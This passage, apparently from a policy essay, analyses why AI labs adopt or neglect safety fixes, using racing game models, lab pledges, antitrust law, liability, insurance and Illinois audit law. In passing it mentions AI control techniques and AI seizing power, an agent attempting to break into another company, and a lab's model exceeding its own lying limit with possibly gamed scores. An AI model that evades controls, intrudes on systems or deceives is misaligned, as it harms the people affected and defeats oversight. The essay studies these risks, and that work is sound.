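METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as a separate project from the November report. Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records for METR. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic says it gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

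A longer investigation could answer the question that OpenAI left out of its review. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether a lab's planned fix would address that cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

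## Whether one lab can act without the others

A lab may know about a failure and have a fix for it, but not adopt the fix because its competitors would not adopt it too. The earlier estimate of the adoption probability included a 0.8 chance that a lab could act without waiting for others, but that figure averages over very different fixes. Any lab can install an alarm on its own test systems whatever its rivals do, so for that fix the chance is close to 1. For a policy of delaying every new model by six months, the chance might be 0.1, which would lower the adoption probability from about 0.10 to about 0.01.

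One can tell such fixes apart by working out what each would be worth to a single lab if its rivals did nothing. Suppose a fix costs $20 million a year, and a lab that adopts it alone loses another $5 million in profit because some customers prefer a rival's less restricted product. If the fix saves that lab $30 million a year in refunds and repairs, the lab gains $5 million by acting alone. The answer can change if the savings depend on what rivals do.

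### Two games with the same costs

Suppose instead that the $30 million is the yearly damage that scandals do to each of two labs, A and B. A scandal at either lab frightens customers away from both, and each lab's fix prevents half of the damage. Each adoption therefore saves both labs $15 million. A lab that adopts alone ends up with 15 − 20 − 5 = −$10 million, while its rival gains 15 + 5 = $20 million without paying for anything. The table gives each lab's yearly gain in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting:

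| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −10, B: 20 |
| A does not adopt | A: 20, B: −10 | A: 0, B: 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A is $10 million better off without the fix. A promise from B does not help, because A would profit from breaking the promise it made in return. A fine of more than $10 million a year for not adopting the fix would make adopting it worthwhile for both labs.

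Now suppose that a scandal at either lab does the full damage to both, perhaps because politicians would respond by restricting the whole industry. One lab's fix then saves nothing while the other lab still has the fault. The costs are the same as before, and so is the gain if both adopt:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −25, B: 5 |
| A does not adopt | A: 5, B: −25 | A: 0, B: 0 |

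Here A does best by copying B. Game theorists call this coordination game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Once both labs have adopted the fix, neither wants to drop it, so a credible promise is enough and nobody has to impose fines. But the promise has to be very credible, because A loses $25 million if it adopts and B doesn't. A should adopt only if it thinks B is more than 83 per cent likely to adopt too.

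### Telling the games apart

Both games can end with neither lab adopting the fix, so non-adoption does not show which game the labs are playing. A lab's statement that it would act if every other lab acted does not show this either, because in both tables the labs prefer joint adoption to none.

How labs respond to a change is better evidence of which problem they face. If one lab adopts a fix, a rival that soon follows suggests a coordination game, while a rival that doesn't and gains customers suggests a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI left ChatGPT's text unmarked for two years after Google began watermarking Gemini's, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better, although OpenAI also had technical doubts. Leaderboards that reward guessing look more like a coordination problem, since better scoring rules would stay in use once widely adopted.

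Whether labs cheat when nobody is checking is another clue to which game they are in. A lab gains by secretly dropping the fix while its rival keeps it in a prisoner's dilemma, but would lose money by doing so in the coordination game. A lab could also measure the customer losses by giving the fix to a random group of users and counting how many leave.

### How the size of the danger matters

People often describe the race to build the most capable AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether it is one depends on how dangerous the players think the race is.

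In its model, two players each choose whether to build a superhuman AI or pause. Winning with an AI that the winner controls is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled AI costs the same amount. If the winner loses control, both players suffer a loss of D. Write p for the chance of that. If both pause, nothing happens. If one player expects the other to pause, building alone is worth

(1 − p)W − pD.

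This is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D), which makes pausing better. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent; if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. But when the other player is building anyway, a player who pauses faces the same danger with no chance of winning, so building is better. The game is therefore a stag hunt above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

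The essay points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. By their own estimates, an agreement to pause could then hold if each could verify that the other was keeping to it. But labs may disagree about p. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lab that puts p at 2 per cent would break the agreement, and a more worried rival that knew this would have no reason to trust it.

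### What models of racing labs show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be so powerful that finishing first matters enormously. A team can move faster by skimping on safety. In equilibrium, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in building the AI.

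Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about one another. Suppose full precautions take six months and a team learns that it is two months behind. It can take the lead by skipping three months of precautions. The leader, expecting this, may skip some too. Without knowing the gap, neither team could tell how large a cut it needed.

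In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

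The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's expected profits from a level start are worth 0.40 if both firms pace and about 0.345 if both race. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but a firm whose rival always races should race too. Between the two limits, the game resembles a stag hunt. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so a lab that publishes safety findings may also make it easier for its rivals to slow down.

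Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, a firm that secretly starts racing gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and responds, but 0.417 if the rival never notices. Pacing yields 0.40, so it lasts only if firms learn of each other's progress quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the labs could shorten the delay before a rival notices.

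The two results about information differ because teams in the earlier model make one decision about safety and cannot react later. A team that knows the gap can only use it to work out how much risk it needs to take to win. In the newer model, firms can respond to each other, so the same knowledge also deters cheating. Frontier labs decide repeatedly, so the newer result seems more relevant to them, except perhaps in the last months of a race that one of them expects to win outright.

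In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even the strategy that supports pacing has the leader keep racing if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The firms in the model also know exactly where the safe limit is, which no real lab does.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of disaster if one of them succeeds rises. Above a certain market size, firms race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative, so a firm could sincerely wish that the race had never started. Mergers, limits on resources and ways of making binding commitments can help in some versions of the model, but not in all.

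### Splitting up the incentive to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to work out which incentives account for most of the racing. Three labs start with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Delay allows safety knowledge to accumulate, and Gan calculates how much cumulative hazard a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. With N labs, the answer is

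Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. In Gan's main scenario, the total is about 8.3 per cent a month, with three parts:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, because later profits are worth less.
- 0.5 points come from an externality, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
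- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

If a common rule set one pace for all three labs, only the first part would remain. Progress would take 69 months instead of 18.

| What the labs do | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
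| All slow down, for a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone reduces risk by only 27 per cent as much as the common rule would. That is still a large reduction, but the lab gives up most of its chance of winning.

Gan calls these figures illustrative. He took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5 points are therefore whatever was needed to reproduce a race of that speed, and do not measure how much real labs care about winning.

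How much the contest matters also depends on whether the calculation removes it before or after the externality. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, those figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

All these models are about trading speed for safety, and slowing down is one of the most expensive precautions a lab can take. They have little bearing on an alarm or a filter that adds 1 per cent to the computing bill.

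### What labs have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing models would predict this change, because a lab has the most to lose by stopping alone when a rival is close behind.

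Pressure for a joint slowdown grew over the summer. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The statement does not bind any company. In September, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing down to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

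Amodei proposed outside evaluators embedded in the labs, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but these commitments don't require either company to develop AI more slowly.

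Embedded evaluators are still a sensible place to start if pacing fails because progress is hidden, but rivals have to learn what the evaluators find. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows why this is difficult, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to make sure they work, appoint an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. It suggests that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

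Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. In his model, if every lab raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the labs also put more into capability research.

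The firmest restraint that autumn was OpenAI's September pause, which the company chose itself and announced without making it conditional on its rivals pausing too.

### The antitrust obstacle

Labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence.

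In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks a decision to stop competing might count as acting alone rather than as an agreement. Assisting the other project would probably need its consent, which could make the arrangement an illegal deal between competitors.

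A lab may avoid even lawful cooperation if it fears an investigation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they would permit. But the fear has not stopped all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, limited to models they had already released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced an information-sharing agreement the same year.

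Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already gives research ventures more lenient treatment and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. An amendment could allow narrow, temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger.
- Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, like the one it passed for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
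- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Labs could ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance.

Labs would need only modest legal changes to share test methods or incident reports, but a joint pause would probably need the first remedy because it restricts output. Antitrust law doesn't excuse a lab for neglecting a fix it can adopt alone, since adopting it involves no agreement with other labs. If the law required every lab to adopt a fix, the labs would not need a private agreement.

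### The case that coordination usually works

It is easy to blame a problem on coordination failure. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes fourteen situations in which competition or bad incentives leave everyone worse off. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. If all of them pay for filters, each earns $700 a month. A farmer who stops filtering earns $999 while the others earn $699 each, so the others stop too, and the lake becomes too polluted for anyone to make a profit.

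José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thinks real people escape such traps much more often than this suggests. He argues that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare because people usually deal with each other repeatedly and care at least a little about others. He cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, and says that whether one happens in a given case is an empirical question. He concedes that education and parts of science fit Alexander's description.

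Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, noting that coffee growers do not keep poisoning their customers and that most communities get most people to contribute. Both replies rely heavily on examples, so they show that cooperation is common but not how common it is among AI companies.

Labs can have reason to keep a deal if they face the same choice every year. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a lab that breaks a deal gains $20 million that year instead of $10 million. If its rival then drops the fix for good, the cheater gains nothing in later years instead of $10 million a year. Keeping the deal is better for any lab that values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. Deals are also easier to keep because there are few frontier labs and they watch each other closely. But repetition helps only if the rival notices the cheating and there is a next year in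 which to respond. Mowshowitz does not extend his optimism to AGI and other extremely powerful optimising systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer of 2026 despite having strong competitors, which supports the objection. By Gan's formula, finishing two weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning by less than one percentage point, from 33 per cent. Finishing a year behind would lower it to about 17 per cent. A lab can therefore take a short pause alone much more easily than a long one. The 2026 pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, and the labs had their own reasons to repair their security.

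Labs have also shared some safety methods that rivals can use, without having to negotiate an agreement first. Anthropic published its work on cheaper classifiers and on inoculation prompting, and it now marks Claude's text with a version of Google DeepMind's watermark. OpenAI helped develop and release classifiers for detecting unhealthy conversations. Publishing can attract staff and improve a company's reputation, so it need not be a sacrifice, and labs may be keeping their most valuable methods to themselves.

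A lab that gives its rivals as the reason it hasn't adopted a fix should therefore be able to estimate how many customers or months it would lose by going first. That loss could be large for a six-month delay, but it is close to zero for an alarm on the lab's own test systems.

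## Deciding what to do with a fix that passes the checks

Suppose a fix is untried, cheap and apparently effective, and there is a believable reason why no lab uses it. Expecting the labs to adopt it once they hear about it would be what Yudkowsky calls the Free Energy Fallacy.

He imagines a system that is meant to cook omelettes but cooks terrible ones. A newcomer with a better recipe expects to take over. But the researchers spend all their time trying to get into prestigious journals. The journals favour authors from well-known institutions, and the grantmakers want applicants who look safe and reputable. All of them might like better omelettes, but none has time, space or money to spare for the recipe. Good cooking would do very little to help the newcomer beat the others at what they actually compete for, which is what taking over would require.

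Getting a lab to use a fix can cost far more than finding it. AI agents can search for a training fix on a small model for less than $1,000 in model fees. If two engineers who each cost $500,000 a year then need three months to rebuild the method in the lab's training system, their time costs $250,000. Their manager also has to give up whatever else they would have built.

Some fixes don't need the lab's help. A law firm that builds a research tool on a commercial model can make the tool answer each question twice and abstain when the answers conflict. This protects only the firm's users, just as Yudkowsky's light bulbs helped only his own household.

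### Two worked estimates

If only a lab can install the fix, the formula for updating on non-adoption is a good place to start. The table applies it to two measures that OpenAI had not adopted at the time, and all the numbers in it are judgements. A lab can add a sycophancy test to its release process by itself, while much of the disadvantage of a text watermark falls on whichever lab adopts it first.

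| Probability | Sycophancy test, March 2025 | Text watermark, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| It works and is worth its cost (q) | 0.6: tests are cheap but might miss some kinds of flattery | 0.5: it can identify long passages, but rewording defeats it |
| Someone noticed it | 0.95: researchers had published tests in 2022 | 1: OpenAI had built one |
| Someone tested it well enough | 0.5: a lab still had to decide what score should stop a launch | 0.9: OpenAI's tool was ready to release |
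| Adoption pays the decider | 0.4: it might prevent a scandal or delay a popular product | 0.6, if rivals do the same: the public liked the idea, but some users did not |
| The lab can act alone | 1: rivals' choices don't affect a test | 0.3: nearly 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if a rival had no watermark |
| Enough time has passed | 0.9: more than two years | 0.8: about a year |
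| Adoption probability (a) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| It would be in use even if useless (b) | 0.05: testing looks responsible | 0.05: so does watermarking |
| **It works, given that OpenAI was not using it** | **57%** | **48%** |

Non-adoption should hardly have changed anyone's mind about either measure. It lowers the estimate for the test from 60 to 57 per cent and the estimate for the watermark from 50 to 48 per cent. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

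| Change | Sycophancy test | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 48% |
| Halve the smallest adoption factor | 59% | 50% |
| Double the smallest adoption factor | 51% | 44% |
| Halve q | 27% | 23% |

The smallest factor is 0.4 for the test (whether adoption is worthwhile for the lab) and 0.3 for the watermark (whether the lab can act alone). Doubling that factor moves the answer by only a few points, while halving q cuts the answer by more than half. Someone unsure about a fix like these will therefore learn more by testing it than by refining a theory of the lab's incentives.

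Anyone making these estimates today knows that OpenAI adopted the test only after a scandal and the watermark only after a law, which probably lowers their estimates of *a*. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the exact figures. The measures have similar adoption probabilities for different reasons, so they need different remedies.

### Matching the action to the blockage

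If nobody has tested the fix, the next step is to run a small test and publish the result, even if it is null. The strength of a null result as evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect a working fix. Suppose a fix has a 30 per cent chance of working, and a useless fix would pass the test 5 per cent of the time. If a working fix would pass 80 per cent of the time, a null result lowers the chance that the fix works to 8 per cent. If a working fix would pass only 30 per cent of the time, a null result lowers that chance only to 24 per cent. A researcher who publishes a null result should therefore say how large an improvement the test could have detected, or others may abandon a good idea because of a weak test.

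If a fix is expensive, the proposer can try to reduce its cost, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But halving a filter's computing bill won't persuade a lab whose real objection is something else, such as the filter annoying paying customers. A cheaper version may also protect less, so it needs its own test.

When the people deciding whether to adopt a fix gain nothing from it, someone has to change their incentives. Leaderboard operators can penalise wrong answers, or a large customer can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a particular test. Labs may respond by improving the score without improving the behaviour, as xAI may have done to get just under its own limit on lying.

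A common rule can help if going first would put any lab at a disadvantage. Europe's marking requirement got OpenAI to watermark ChatGPT's text, but only in Europe. A rule can also lock in a poor fix. If a law had named a particular watermark in 2024, labs might have had to keep using it after somebody invented one that survived editing. A private agreement between labs could be quicker than a law but may raise antitrust problems.

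Some blockages take much less work to clear. If nobody at the lab has noticed the fix, an email may be enough, and a fix published last month may only need time.

Removing one obstacle to adoption leaves the others in place. Perfect testing would have raised the sycophancy check's probability of adoption from 0.17 to 0.34, so a good check would still probably have gone unused. A fix that is adopted can also do harm. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes work that creates a false sense of security. For example, a lab that installs a weak alarm may stop looking for a better one.

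### Would the lab have done it anyway?

A proposer can get a fix adopted and still make little difference if the lab would soon have done something similar. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay from September 2026, argues that this applies to much of the safety work done outside labs and some done inside them.

Part of the argument is that safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company funds it until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity pays for work the company was about to fund, the company can spend the money it saves on something else, perhaps on developing AI faster.

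The other part concerns warning signs, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Visible incidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. As that effort reduces incidents, people worry less and the effort falls. The essay compares this to a thermostat. Outside work that prevents incidents therefore also removes some of the alarm that would have led others to do more.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the industry would have 20 serious incidents a year with no safety work, and each $10 million of work prevents one. Labs spend $40 million a year for every incident that still happens, so their spending settles at $160 million, which leaves four incidents. If a charity adds $50 million of similar work, enough to prevent five incidents, labs cut their own spending to $120 million and the total falls by only one, to three.

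The result depends heavily on how strongly labs respond. If they spend only $10 million per incident, they start out spending $100 million, with ten incidents. The charity's $50 million then prevents 2.5 incidents, leaving 7.5. That is half as many as it would prevent if labs did not respond. Only an unlimited response from labs would cancel out the charity's money completely.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* exempts work that labs have little commercial reason to do and that does not reduce warning signs, such as ambitious alignment research or methods for verifying a treaty. It recommends funding political advocacy, though it acknowledges that technology companies may respond by lobbying more. It also accepts that the thermostat can be slow and jerky, and that employees who care about safety may do a better job than commercial incentives require.

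The essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* divides problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can recognise them. It argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving that problem mainly brings the release forward, before the problems they don't understand are solved. This assumes that labs are cautious, which they aren't always. For example, xAI released a coding model that was well over the company's own published limit for lying.

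A lab may also take more risk because a safety method makes risk-taking less dangerous, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* uses AI as its running example but takes no position on whether the effect is large in AI.

A simple model shows how a safety fix could backfire if the lab responds by building a more capable AI. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), where C is how capable an AI the lab builds and S is the amount of safety knowledge. The lab's payoff is C + 1 if it avoids disaster and zero if it does not, so its best choice is C = S − 1. When S is 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If S doubles to 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47 per cent. If the lab had left C at 1, the chance would have risen to 78 per cent. The model makes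 this backfire likely by assuming that a lab always gains from more capability and can increase it at no cost. In practice, computing power and customer demand limit how far a lab can go.

### Replies to the displacement argument

The commercial half of the argument applies the adoption inference to the future, so it depends on the same conditions, such as whether anyone at the lab has noticed the fix and whether the lab would benefit from adopting it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process more than two years after researchers had published such tests, and Anthropic did not check that its contractor's offline tests were really offline. An outsider who had got either company to act sooner would not have duplicated work the company was about to do.

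Getting a fix into use earlier also has value, even if the lab would eventually have built it. Suppose a fix prevents $10 million of harm a month, and the lab would have built it in nine months. Outside researchers have a 20 per cent chance of getting it into use after three months. Success would prevent six months of harm, worth $60 million, so the attempt is worth $12 million on average. If the lab would have built the fix in four months anyway, the attempt is worth only $2 million. Both figures are much less than the value of the fix over its whole life, as the displacement argument implies, but a project that costs $500,000 would be worthwhile either way. A published fix can also help smaller developers that would never have paid for the research.

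The argument about warning signs has a more troubling implication. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* suggests that labs should perhaps not yet use control techniques, which limit the damage a misbehaving AI can do, while AI systems are too weak to seize power from people. Failures would then stay visible while the world could still survive them. Labs should switch the controls on once AI systems could take over without them. The essay notes that this point is hard to identify and that controls take time to set up.

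The chance that an incident will prompt a good law is a poor reason to leave a preventable harm in place. The victims would certainly suffer, while the benefit depends on politicians noticing the incident, drawing the right lesson and passing a good law. If an incident does $100 million of damage and has a 5 per cent chance of producing a law that prevents $1 billion of damage, allowing it loses $50 million on average. Assuming that the law would prevent $10 billion of damage reverses the answer, but the case then rests on a guess about politics. The essay itself says the harm from suppressing warnings would be small, because early small incidents can also lead to work that prevents larger ones.

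Labs can also prevent attacks without hiding the warning. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into another company records the attempt, and the lab can publish the record. When labs keep such records secret, requiring disclosure is better than letting the attacks succeed.

### Making labs pay for harm

Liability changes the payoff most directly. In the earlier example, a fix cost a lab $20 million a year but was worth at most $15 million to it, while people who weren't its customers bore $70 million of the harm. If courts made the lab pay for just a tenth of that $70 million, the fix would save it another $7 million and become profitable to adopt.

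Liability gives a lab a reason to take precautions only if victims can trace the harm to the lab and the lab can pay for it. Suppose a lab worth $20 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an average of $500 million a year. But the lab can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution would save it only $100 million a year, less than the precaution costs, and it has no financial reason to act. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users are too recent to show whether liability changes which safety measures labs adopt.

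### Mandatory insurance

A government could require labs to insure themselves against disasters they could not pay for. If the lab in this example bought $80 billion of cover at a price equal to the expected payout, it would pay $800 million a year. The precaution would cut that to $400 million, saving more than it costs. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the lab has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the price stays the same and the lab has even less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

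Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can monitor customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. But they have sometimes underpriced coverage to win business, or rewarded customers for superficial compliance. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to discourage those and managers are most likely to underestimate them. Insurance adds less for ordinary product failures, which customers already punish.

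For AI, Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophic risks at a few major developers. Ideally, the developers would all use one specialised insurer that they owned together, so each would help pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to insist that the others take precautions. The law would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout thinks a broad mandate that also covered routine accidents would work less well, and that his preferred arrangement is unlikely to arise without government action.

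Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research. He bases his case on economic theory and the record of insurance in other industries, including nuclear power and cybersecurity. There is no evidence yet of how such a mandate would affect frontier labs. Insurers would find pricing especially hard because they cannot estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past claims.

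### Required audits

In Illinois, by contrast, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The audits start in 2028.

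The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. That could help with problems outsiders can't see. An auditor with access to internal records might find a failure like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in running its bioweapon classifiers on contractors' conversations.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including the safety framework that the developer writes for itself, so an audit does not force a lab to adopt any particular fix. An audit becomes useful to someone proposing a fix once the fix is in the framework, because the lab then has to show that it is using the fix. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, calls for developers to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus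 best practices. Getting a fix accepted as a standard practice may therefore be one way to get it audited.

The Act covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Neither a sycophancy test nor a text watermark would normally count as a precaution against those risks.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The earlier version of the bill bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids tying the fee to the audit's findings, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. That version also gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but with redactions, so the public may not see the most useful evidence.

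Levi and colleagues report a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's sales, and for the largest labs the share is far smaller. If following a rule costs $20 million a year, the fine alone will not make a lab follow it. A published finding that a lab broke its own rules might hurt the lab more than the fine, by driving away customers or drawing political attention. The Act does little to strengthen liability, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it and, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, it gives private citizens no right to sue.

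The audits start in 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether they make labs safer. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from MultiState, points out that this leaves roughly a year and a half from the signing to build the necessary expertise. Researchers could make the effects easier to measure by recording now which precautions each lab says it uses and comparing those records with the first audit reports.
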